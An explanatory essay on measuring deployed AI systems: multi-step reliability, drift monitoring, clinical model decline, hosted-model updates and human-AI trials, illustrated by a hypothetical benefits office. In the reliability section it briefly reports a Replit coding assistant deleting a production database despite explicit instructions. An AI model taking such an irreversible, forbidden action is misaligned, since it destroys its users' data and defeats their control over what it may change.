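An agent that needs 20 steps to handle a claimant's letter must get 99.7% of its steps right to finish 95% of cases correctly. This calculation overstates the accuracy needed if errors cluster in a few difficult cases, as they did in Humanity's First Exam, or if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes.

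The same reasoning applies to METR's 50% horizon, a common measure of progress. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes it as the task length at which a model's success rate on one try drops to 50%. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 73 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on fairly short tasks.

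Checking each step and retrying the failures can keep a long task from failing. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time, a check catches some of the errors without rejecting correct work, and the agent gets one retry.

| Errors the check catches | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 86% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

These figures assume that a retry has the same 95% chance of success as the first attempt. If half the errors would recur on every retry, success over 20 steps would be less than 60%, even with a check that catches 90% of errors. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time on one try and 83.6% of the time at least once in four tries, so it would gain a lot from retries if something could pick out the right answer. GPT-6.2 Astra would only go from 97.8% to 97.9%. To fix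 its remaining errors, the office would need a different model, a tool or a person.

A retry also can't help with a step that nobody can undo. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI coding assistant from Replit that deleted an entire production database in July 2025, despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. In the benefits office, closing a claim or sending a decision to a claimant would be such a step, so the check has to come before it.

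### When one success is enough

Some uses need only one success. A mathematician looking for a proof can run a model a thousand times and use a proof checker to discard the failures. With a 1% chance per try, at least one attempt will almost certainly work. A programmer with good tests can do something similar. For both, pass@k is the right measure, as long as checking takes little effort and catches bad answers. Someone who wants story ideas may prefer variety, since a writing assistant that always produced the same plot would be little help.

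Other uses need every try to succeed because nobody checks the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that assist a person, who can reject a bad suggestion, from systems that act on their own. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended. The benefits office's email replies are an unattended use. Consistency also matters there for fairness, because claimants in the same situation should get the same answer.

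Failures that are always the same are often easier to work around. If a model always misreads one type of form, the office can send those forms to a clerk, but it can't do this if the model might misread any form. However, consistent failures affect the same people each time. A claimant whose handwriting the model can never read won't succeed by writing again, while one whose form was misread by chance might. The office should therefore find out which kind of failure it has. It could run 200 real questions through the model five times each, then once more in different words, and have someone read every answer that changed and a sample of those that didn't.

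The office could also remove most of the variation in replies to common eligibility questions by having staff write and approve one answer to each question and using the model only to choose which answer to send. Two students who asked about their rent would then get different replies only if the model matched their emails to different questions.

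## Performance as the world and the system change over time

A test result describes a system in the period when the test took place. A year after the benefits office tested its sorter, claimants may write about different problems, teams may have new duties, and the vendor may have replaced the model. The formula for effectiveness therefore needs a date:

E(t) = Σₛ p(s, t) × g(s, t)

Drift can change the mix of cases (p), the success rates (g), or both. The office would have to know where each letter should have gone to calculate E(t) directly, and it usually learns that late or never. Most monitoring therefore relies on signals that arrive sooner.

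### Four sources of change

The inputs can change. More claimants might write by hand, or a new scanner might produce paler images. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of new laboratory instruments that shift the values a hospital's model receives.

The right answers can change while the inputs stay the same. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, point out that international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, so models trained on the old definition were predicting sepsis as doctors no longer defined it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the same model had an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three definitions the researchers applied.

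Users' behaviour can change too, partly in response to the system. A clerk who corrects half of the wrong labels on handwritten letters, and wrongly changes a few correct ones, raises success from 80% to 88.4%. If the clerk becomes less careful after months of mostly correct labels and corrects only a fifth of the errors, success drops to 82.4%. Hospital staff also accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, according to *From model failure to system harm*. Claimants may adapt as well. If they learn that letters mentioning eviction get a quick reply, more letters will mention it.

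Finally, the system itself changes when somebody updates it. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a software release, although the buses and the traffic rules had not changed.

### A change that leaves the letters the same

Suppose the benefits office moves one subject from the housing team to a new debt team. This subject accounts for 500 letters a month, or 5% of the total, all of them typed. The sorter used to get 490 of these right. It still sends those 490 to the housing team, which no longer handles them, so mistakes rise from 370 to 860 a month and E falls from 96.3% to 91.4%.

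This is concept shift, so a monitor that compares this month's post with last month's would show no change. The sorter's confidence scores would also stay the same.

The housing team would notice on the first morning. If it forwards the letters, the office's count of forwarded letters will jump. But if its officers still know how to handle the subject and keep the letters, the count won't change. The most reliable way to detect this kind of change is for the manager who plans the reorganisation to tell whoever runs the sorter.

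### Comparing inputs with a reference period

Many companies monitor inputs with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the cases into categories and compares each category's current share, aⱼ, with its share in a reference period, bⱼ:

PSI = Σⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ) × ln(aⱼ / bⱼ)

Suppose handwritten letters rise from 9% to 19% of the post, typed letters fall from 90% to 80%, and urgent letters stay at 1%. The typed letters contribute 0.0118 to the PSI and the handwritten ones 0.0747, for a total of 0.0865.

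By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, and one of 0.25 or more means action is needed. Ba (2026) argues in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these cut-offs have no statistical justification. They also don't account for how well the system handles each category. In this example, the PSI counts as "little change", yet E drops to 94.5%, below the office's 95% threshold.

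Chance alone can produce a larger PSI when there are fewer cases. If nothing has changed between samples of n and m letters, PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are categories. With three categories, it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. For two months of 10,000 letters each, a PSI above 0.0012 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. A rise in the share of handwritten letters from 9% to 10.1% would exceed this limit but lower E by only 0.2 points. For two batches of 100 letters each, the limit is 0.12, and the conventional cut-off of 0.10 would raise a false alarm in about 8% of comparisons.

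False alarms become much more common with small batches and many features. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. With a PSI cut-off of 0.2, alarms occurred on all 30 days at 50 cases a day, on about 12 days at 150 cases, on 1.6 days at 200 and on none from 300 upwards. Ba's formula helps explain this, since it gives an average PSI of about 0.18 for each feature from chance alone with ten categories and 50 new cases.

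The benefits office gets nearly 500 letters on a working day, so it could check its post as a whole every day. Only about five of those letters are urgent, which is too few for a daily check of urgent letters alone. Checking 20 features a day at the 5% level would also produce one false alarm a day on average. A stricter level for each feature prevents most of these false alarms, but Singh found that it also made some detectors miss more real changes.

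Once the office knows the new mix, it can reweight the old results to calculate the 94.5% directly and see whether the change matters, provided the success rates have not changed.

### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

A model that reports its confidence in each answer offers a way to estimate accuracy without knowing the right answers. The estimate is the average confidence over M cases:

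estimated accuracy = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_M) / M

If the sorter labels four letters with confidences of 99%, 98%, 95% and 60%, its average confidence is 88%, so it should get about 88% of such letters right. This estimate is reliable only if the model is well calibrated, and neural networks tend to be overconfident. Developers therefore adjust the confidences on labelled validation data until their average matches the model's accuracy on that data, then apply the same adjustment to new cases.

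Adjusting a model's confidence in the same way for all classes can make it less accurate for rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that models trained on unbalanced data are often too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. It cut the error in estimating performance by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. Li and colleagues mainly studied changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner, which alter the inputs but not the right answers.

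That limitation is common. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels usually assume that the relation between input and correct answer has not changed. After the benefits office's reorganisation, the office would have an estimate within a day, but it would still be 96.3% when the true figure was 91.4%.

Some methods are designed to ignore harmless changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tested one called D3M, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. D3M raised few alarms when the data had changed over time but the model's performance had barely dropped, and it detected artificial shifts that clearly reduced performance. Such a method could spare the office an investigation when claimants start using pink paper, but it would not be enough on its own to deal with the reorganisation.

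### Checking a labelled sample

The most direct method is to have a person judge a random sample. Suppose a clerk checks 200 letters a week, which takes an hour and 40 minutes. At the original success rate, the clerk will find about seven mistakes. If the office investigates whenever the clerk finds 14 or more, it will have about one false alarm a year.

After the reorganisation, the average rises to about 17 mistakes. The office then has an 82% chance of an alarm in the first week and 97% within two weeks. But the clerk has to know about the new debt team, because someone working from the old list of duties would mark the misdirected letters as correct. The smaller decline caused by more handwriting would trigger an alarm in only about one week in five.

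| Monitor | More handwriting (E = 94.5%) | Reorganisation (E = 91.4%) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI on type of letter | Detects it within a day | Misses it | Frequent with small batches |
| Average confidence | Detects it within a day or so if well calibrated | Misses it | Possible when letters look unusual but are easy |
| Weekly check of 200 letters | Takes about five weeks on average | Usually detects it in the first week | About one a year |

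Checking more often makes false alarms harder to control, because each check is another chance for one. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes PITMonitor, a method that limits false alarms however long the monitoring continues. It detected one kind of partial, expanding drift in 96.2% of runs, but after an average of 1,919 cases. If the office supplied 200 checked letters a week, detection would take an average of nearly ten weeks.

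In medicine, some labels can't be collected sooner because they depend on patient outcomes that haven't happened yet. Among four hospital systems described in *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), outcomes took 1 to 3 days to arrive for a model predicting transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis model, and 2 to 8 weeks for a model that supported diagnosis.

### Decline in deployed clinical systems

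Kopanitsa followed those four systems for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds in that time. The table gives each system's results in validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
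|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

After six months, the AUROC of the deterioration and sepsis models had hardly changed, but their predicted risks had already become unreliable. This would affect a hospital that sends a doctor to every patient with a predicted risk above 20%, even though the models still ranked patients well. The system for scans lost more of its ability to rank, so a hospital should track both AUROC and the reliability of the predicted risks.

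Calibration got worse mainly in months when more inputs were missing or late, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran. Changes in patient demographics had little connection with the decline. These are associations at one organisation, so they don't prove that missing data caused it. But a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, so the count is a useful early warning.

The largest recent study examined a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients likely to be hospitalised or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the original 2016 model to five years of records from 7.2 million veterans. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who were then hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000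 more false positives in the final year.

Most of that drop comes from label shift. The share of patients who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the score kept flagging the top tenth. If the model had caught the same share of cases and wrongly flagged the same share of other patients as in 2016, this fall alone would have reduced the 18.3% to about 15%. The model's AUROC stayed stable. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline before the pandemic, but the results for the years before January 2019, when the health service began using the score, are reconstructed.

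A stable AUROC can also hide a practical failure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* took a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on emergency patients from six later years. Its AUROC was slightly higher in the later years (0.875, against 0.860 in training), but the average daily error in its bed forecast, which would matter much more to a bed manager, rose from 0.04 to 7.4.

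Performance doesn't always decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but warns against treating that figure as the share of deployed tools that will get worse. An office that keeps receiving similar post may have little drift for years.

### When a system changes what it predicts

Some systems are used to prevent the events they predict, which makes their accuracy harder to measure later. Suppose the benefits office uses a model to identify claimants who are likely to miss a deadline. The model flags 100 of 1,000 claimants. Without help, 60 of those 100 would miss the deadline, as would 45 of the other 900. Staff telephone everyone flagged, and the calls prevent 50 of the 60 missed deadlines.

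| | Without calls | With calls |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines | 105 | 55 |
| Flagged claimants who missed a deadline | 60% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The model now looks hardly better than guessing, although it has helped cut missed deadlines by almost half. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy might recommend withdrawing it. Something similar may have happened to the deterioration and sepsis models in Kopanitsa's study, since hospital staff acted on their warnings. The study did not examine how much those actions helped patients, so some of the fall in AUROC could be due to staff preventing the outcomes the models predicted.

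A model's measured performance can also rise because its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and now wants to spare some patients the side effects. A model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. Because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, these patients die sooner than they would have with treatment. The survival gap between them and the other patients widens, and the model's AUROC rises.

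The researchers proved that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, where doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations with realistic treatment effects, some harmful policies raised AUROC by more than 0.1. They also showed that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has been useless for their decisions, because patients with a given predicted risk have the same outcomes as before.

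In that simple setting, evaluators can tell benefit from harm if they know whether the predicted event is good or bad, what doctors did before, and whether AUROC rose or fell. In the benefits office, the event is bad, nobody made calls before, and AUROC fell, which points to a benefit. Real hospitals are rarely this simple, because doctors already treat some patients and not others.

Feedback also distorts the data used to train the next version of a model. If the office retrains its deadline model on data from the year when it made the calls, the model will learn that claimants like those it flagged miss only 10% of deadlines. It may then stop flagging them, in which case the calls would stop and the missed deadlines would return. Fosset and colleagues describe the same loop for sepsis warnings that prompt early treatment. The developer needs at least a record of who received a call.

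### New versions of hosted language models

The benefits office can keep its letter sorter unchanged for years, but the language model that answers its emails runs on a provider's servers. The provider may update the model without changing its name, or alter the software and hidden instructions around it. It may also retire a version and require customers to move to another by a set date. Any of these changes can alter the replies overnight, even though the office has done nothing. NIST's *Measure*, a playbook for its risk framework, recommends monitoring third-party tools and comparing a system's performance before and after deployment.

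A tester can detect many of these changes with a regression test, a fixed set of cases rerun after every update to check whether anything has stopped working. The office could keep 500 real emails, each with an answer approved by staff. Suppose the old version gets 470 right and the new one gets 475. The new version scores higher, but it may have corrected 20 old mistakes and made 15 new ones, and if all 15 concern appeal deadlines, the office should not switch.

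Because a language model's answers vary between tries, the office should first run the test several times on the old version to learn how many answers change by chance. It can then run the test every week to catch unannounced updates. When a change is announced, the office can test both versions while the old one is still available. If the provider sells dated versions, choosing one prevents most unexpected changes until the provider retires it.

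*AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI that changes over time, applies fixed limits to such a test. In a demonstration with public sepsis data, it ran a model on the same 4,067 patients at 11 assessments. It automatically rejected any version that detected less than 65% of sepsis cases and sent any version between 65% and 66% to clinicians for review. This one-point gap is very narrow for a test of this size. Estimating a detection rate of 65% to within one point would take about 8,700 patients with sepsis, more than twice the total number of patients in the test.

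Like any small test, a set of 500 emails misses many rare problems. Its approved answers also go out of date. If the benefits office tested its letter sorter on old letters after the reorganisation without updating the labels, a new version that correctly sent letters to the debt team would lose about five points for doing so.

### Retraining, rollback and withdrawal

The right response to a decline in performance depends on its cause. Rolling back to the previous version helps when an update caused the decline, but not when the world has changed. If the model still ranks cases well and only its predicted risks are off, recalibration may be enough. If the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, the developer usually has to retrain the model. High Time for Pathology AI recommends finding the cause before retraining and setting two limits in advance, one that triggers an investigation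 and one that stops the system.

To handle the reorganisation, the office could start with a rule that sends the debt team every letter the sorter identifies as being about the moved subject. The developer could then relabel the old letters on that subject and retrain the sorter on them, without waiting for new ones. Until the fix works, a clerk could sort letters on that subject by hand. The office would need to withdraw the sorter only if it could not separate the affected letters from the rest.

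More frequent retraining isn't necessarily better. In the simulation of hospital admissions, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months raised it to 0.892. Each retrained model is also a new system that may do worse at something the old one did well, so it needs the same tests as any other update.

Medical regulation used to slow even small updates, because a manufacturer might need a new review for each significant change. The US Food and Drug Administration now accepts predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will check them. It can then make those changes without a new application. A plan might allow recalibration but require a new submission for a different type of model.

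Fosset and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical sepsis model whose predictions become unreliable for patients aged 70 or over. The hospital switches off alerts for that group and finds that a change in workflow has altered when the data arrive. Engineers recalibrate the model within the plan's limits, then run it for seven days without showing doctors its output. If it passes, they switch the alerts back on. Seven days seems short, since sepsis outcomes took up to 14 days to arrive in Kopanitsa's study.

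A change plan covers the changes a manufacturer intends to make, but drift often starts with something the manufacturer doesn't control. FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a consultation that closed on 1 December 2025, noted that many AI devices are still evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict performance in changing conditions. It asked hospitals and manufacturers what they measure, how they combine automatic monitoring with expert review, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how users' habits affect performance over time. It asked especially about methods already in large-scale clinical use.

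### Monitoring and evidence of benefit

Even perfect monitoring of a model does not show whether the model does any good. Fosset and colleagues distinguish three activities that hospitals tend to confuse. Performance monitoring tracks the model and its use, including calibration, missing data and the number of alerts. Clinical impact monitoring tracks what happens to patients, such as deaths and length of stay. Producing causal evidence means finding out whether the system caused those outcomes, which requires comparing them with what would have happened without it.

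A model's predictive accuracy and its effect on patients can change separately. A sepsis model may stay accurate but stop benefiting patients because doctors no longer respond to its alerts. Its predictions may also get worse without harming anyone, because doctors have learned when to ignore them. Clinical outcomes also take time to appear, so a hospital that investigates only after deaths rise will be too late to prevent those deaths.

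Fosset and colleagues propose rules for moving from one activity to another. If the model loses a little calibration with no measurable effect on patients, the hospital should keep monitoring it. If the model gets worse for a vulnerable group and patients may be suffering, the hospital should pause it for that group, correct it, and run a study that measures both the model's performance and patients' outcomes. After a major failure, or a change in the definition of the disease, the hospital should stop using the system until a full trial shows that it still helps. Hospitals would have to set the actual limits themselves.

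The benefits office could monitor the same things on a smaller scale. It might find that the sorter's accuracy has stayed at 96% and that fewer claimants have lost their homes since it was installed. But rents may also have fallen that year, or the council may have hired more housing officers, so the office could not tell from those figures alone whether the sorter had helped anyone keep their home.

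## Results in people's hands and against their expectations

Monitoring the sorter's labels doesn't tell the benefits office what happens once staff act on them. Suppose clerks check every team the sorter suggests, correcting 30% of the wrong suggestions and overruling 2% of the right ones. The share of letters that reach the right team is then

0.963 × 0.98 + 0.037 × 0.30 = 95.5%

The sorter alone gets 96.3% of letters right. Each month, the clerks correct 111 of its errors but misdirect 193 letters it had right, because it makes 26 times as many right suggestions as wrong ones. If they keep overruling 2% of the right suggestions, they have to correct more than 52% of the wrong ones for their checking to improve accuracy.

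The office can find this out with little work if its software records both the suggested team and the clerk's choice. The two results can differ only on letters where a clerk changed the suggestion, about 300 a month. Someone can judge those in two and a half hours.

### Members of the public using medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a much larger loss. They gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of an illness, written as if the reader had it. Each person had to choose a course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

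The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 answers from each group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
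|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average. People using them did so in less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

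Part of the loss occurred because people gave the models too little information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss arose from the models' answers and how people used them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. The models' inconsistency also contributed to the loss. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

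Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

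The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be better at prompting users for missing symptoms. The participants were also not ill, so they had less reason to persist than someone in pain. But the comparison with the control group is fair, because both groups read the same scenarios under the same conditions.

### Breast screening in Sweden

AI support did much better in a trial of routine breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. The AI system sent each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

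| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening missed and a doctor diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would make these cancers more common. The researchers decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so they could rule out an increase of more than 20% but could not show a reduction.

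Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a little from fewer interval cancers. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, against 5.0 without it. The sensitivity of 80.5% is 6.4 divided by the sum of 6.4 and the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, so the extra detections are probably good news but don't yet prove that fewer women will die. The saving in labour is more certain, since the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%.

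### Customer service and programming

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in ordinary office work. For four weeks in early 2024, the online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 customer-service agents, chosen at random from 5,940 with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it, and the agent could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

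Agents with access to the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster. Their average customer rating rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within three days with the same problem did not change. These figures measure the effect of having access, and agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. The estimated effects of using the suggestions are roughly four times as large, again with no change in repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave agents no new authority to grant refunds or exchanges, so it could improve the conversation without improving the outcome.

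Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings and lowered them by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. The highest-rated agents' customers also came back slightly more often. These agents spent more time in other chats when they used the assistant, which left the first customer waiting.

Chance may explain some of this pattern. Each agent got only about 33 ratings a month, so the lowest group must have included some who were unlucky and would have recovered anyway. Comparing them with similarly low-rated agents who had no assistant should remove this effect. But the ratings of the lowest group with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, about as much as the estimated benefit, which would mean that the agents without it hardly recovered. The rise in repeat contacts among the best agents is harder to attribute to chance,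 because the researchers did not use repeat contacts to sort agents into groups.

A more recent case in software began in June 2026, when an American export control directive cut off access to the model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable users with 8,908 developers who never used it. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so there may have been no effect. Five ordinary model upgrades didn't raise the share.

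The title claims more than this evidence supports. More than 92% of the Fable users' pull requests were already being merged before the model came out, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A better model might have produced better code or let people take on harder problems, but the merge rate would not have reflected either. The study is good evidence that an 11-point gain on a benchmark does not produce a visible gain in merge rate.

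### What separates success from failure

These trials differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but some differences are plausible explanations. In breast screening, the AI system receives the complete image, whereas a chatbot receives only what a person thinks to mention. The screening trial also put trained radiologists in charge of the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where a system points to something in an image, and treats open-ended diagnosis separately.

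Even experts working with images don't always do better with AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than both groups. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider review of experiments, which found that people with AI did better on average than people without it, but often did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

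How the work is divided may matter more. The Swedish system used its own assessment to decide where a second radiologist was needed. The benefits office could ask its clerks to check only the 10% of letters where the sorter's confidence is lowest, which contain 259 of its 370 errors. If the clerks still correct 30% of wrong suggestions and change 2% of right ones to wrong ones, they fix 78 errors and introduce 15. The success rate rises to 96.9%, with a tenth of the checking.

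Results also depend on users' skill. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. The model improved performance on average, but the gains depended on how well people drew out, filtered and checked its answers. Those who did this poorly gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor previous knowledge predicted who would benefit. Giving participants a map of the subject's concepts narrowed the differences, which suggests that an organisation can make up for some lack of skill by structuring the work.

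A test of such skill has an awkward property when the AI is good. Suppose a candidate either does the human part of a task properly, with probability F, or just hands in the AI's answer, which is right with probability c. Peh and colleagues write the chance of success as

P = c + (1 − c) × F

They show that copying from the AI reduces the information a task provides about the person to a fraction 1 − c/P of what it would otherwise be, where c is the AI's success rate alone and P is the candidate's. If the AI alone is right 80% of the time and the candidate 90%, that fraction is 11%, so the tester needs nine times as many tasks to learn as much. Likewise, a user trial in which the AI alone nearly always succeeds will provide very little information about what its users contribute.

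### How to measure expectations

Written requirements, such as the office's 95% threshold, are the simplest expectations to check because results can be compared with them exactly. But they cover only what their author thought of, and the clerks may never have read them.

Evaluators usually ask users how satisfied they are. Ratings are the right measure of whether customers felt well treated, but in the Alibaba trial they rose while just as many customers returned with the same problem. Customers also rated only about 15% of chats, and those who did may not be typical.

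A third method is to ask people to predict the result before they use a system, then compare the prediction with what happened. It is the only of these methods that shows whether users' beliefs are accurate. It works best if evaluators also ask users afterwards what they think happened, because they may not notice that their prediction was wrong.

Continued use is harder to fake than a good rating because it takes people's time or money. But people also keep using systems because their employer requires it, and stop for reasons unrelated to quality. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of its users' pull requests before the suspension and in 27% after access returned. Users may have been disappointed with it, or they may have settled into another model. Use varied widely in the Alibaba trial too, where from the start 18% of agents never used the assistant and 6% used it in every chat.

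### Developers who felt faster and worked more slowly

In the best-known comparison of predictions with results, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

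The researchers measured the change in average time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

| | Change in time | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' prediction | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

Experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. The 95% interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even the lower end is far from a 20% speed-up.

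The measured times also came from the developers, who noted how long they spent on each task, with screen recordings as a check. Their times for individual tasks were accurate enough to reveal a slowdown that they didn't notice overall. An evaluator measuring speed should therefore collect times for single tasks and compare them, rather than rely on users to make the comparison.

The developers were experts working on large, mature projects with strict standards, where AI helps least. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't apply to other settings or later models. The study also measured only time, and a developer might reasonably accept a slower method that is less tiring.

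### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. For the original developers, AI now reduced task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new ones, it reduced task time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

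METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

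Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds 20 of those 40 tasks from the experiment, the measured saving on the remaining 80 is 12.5%, even if every task is timed correctly and assigned at random. Randomisation doesn't correct this error because it only makes the two groups within the experiment comparable with each other.

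METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and others struggled to record their time because they did other things while an agent worked. METR thinks it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

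An alternative is to ask people how much AI helps them. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median estimates were three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the wording. The estimates for speed and value differ because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needs one. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could inspect the public work of two of the seven people with the most extreme answers, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

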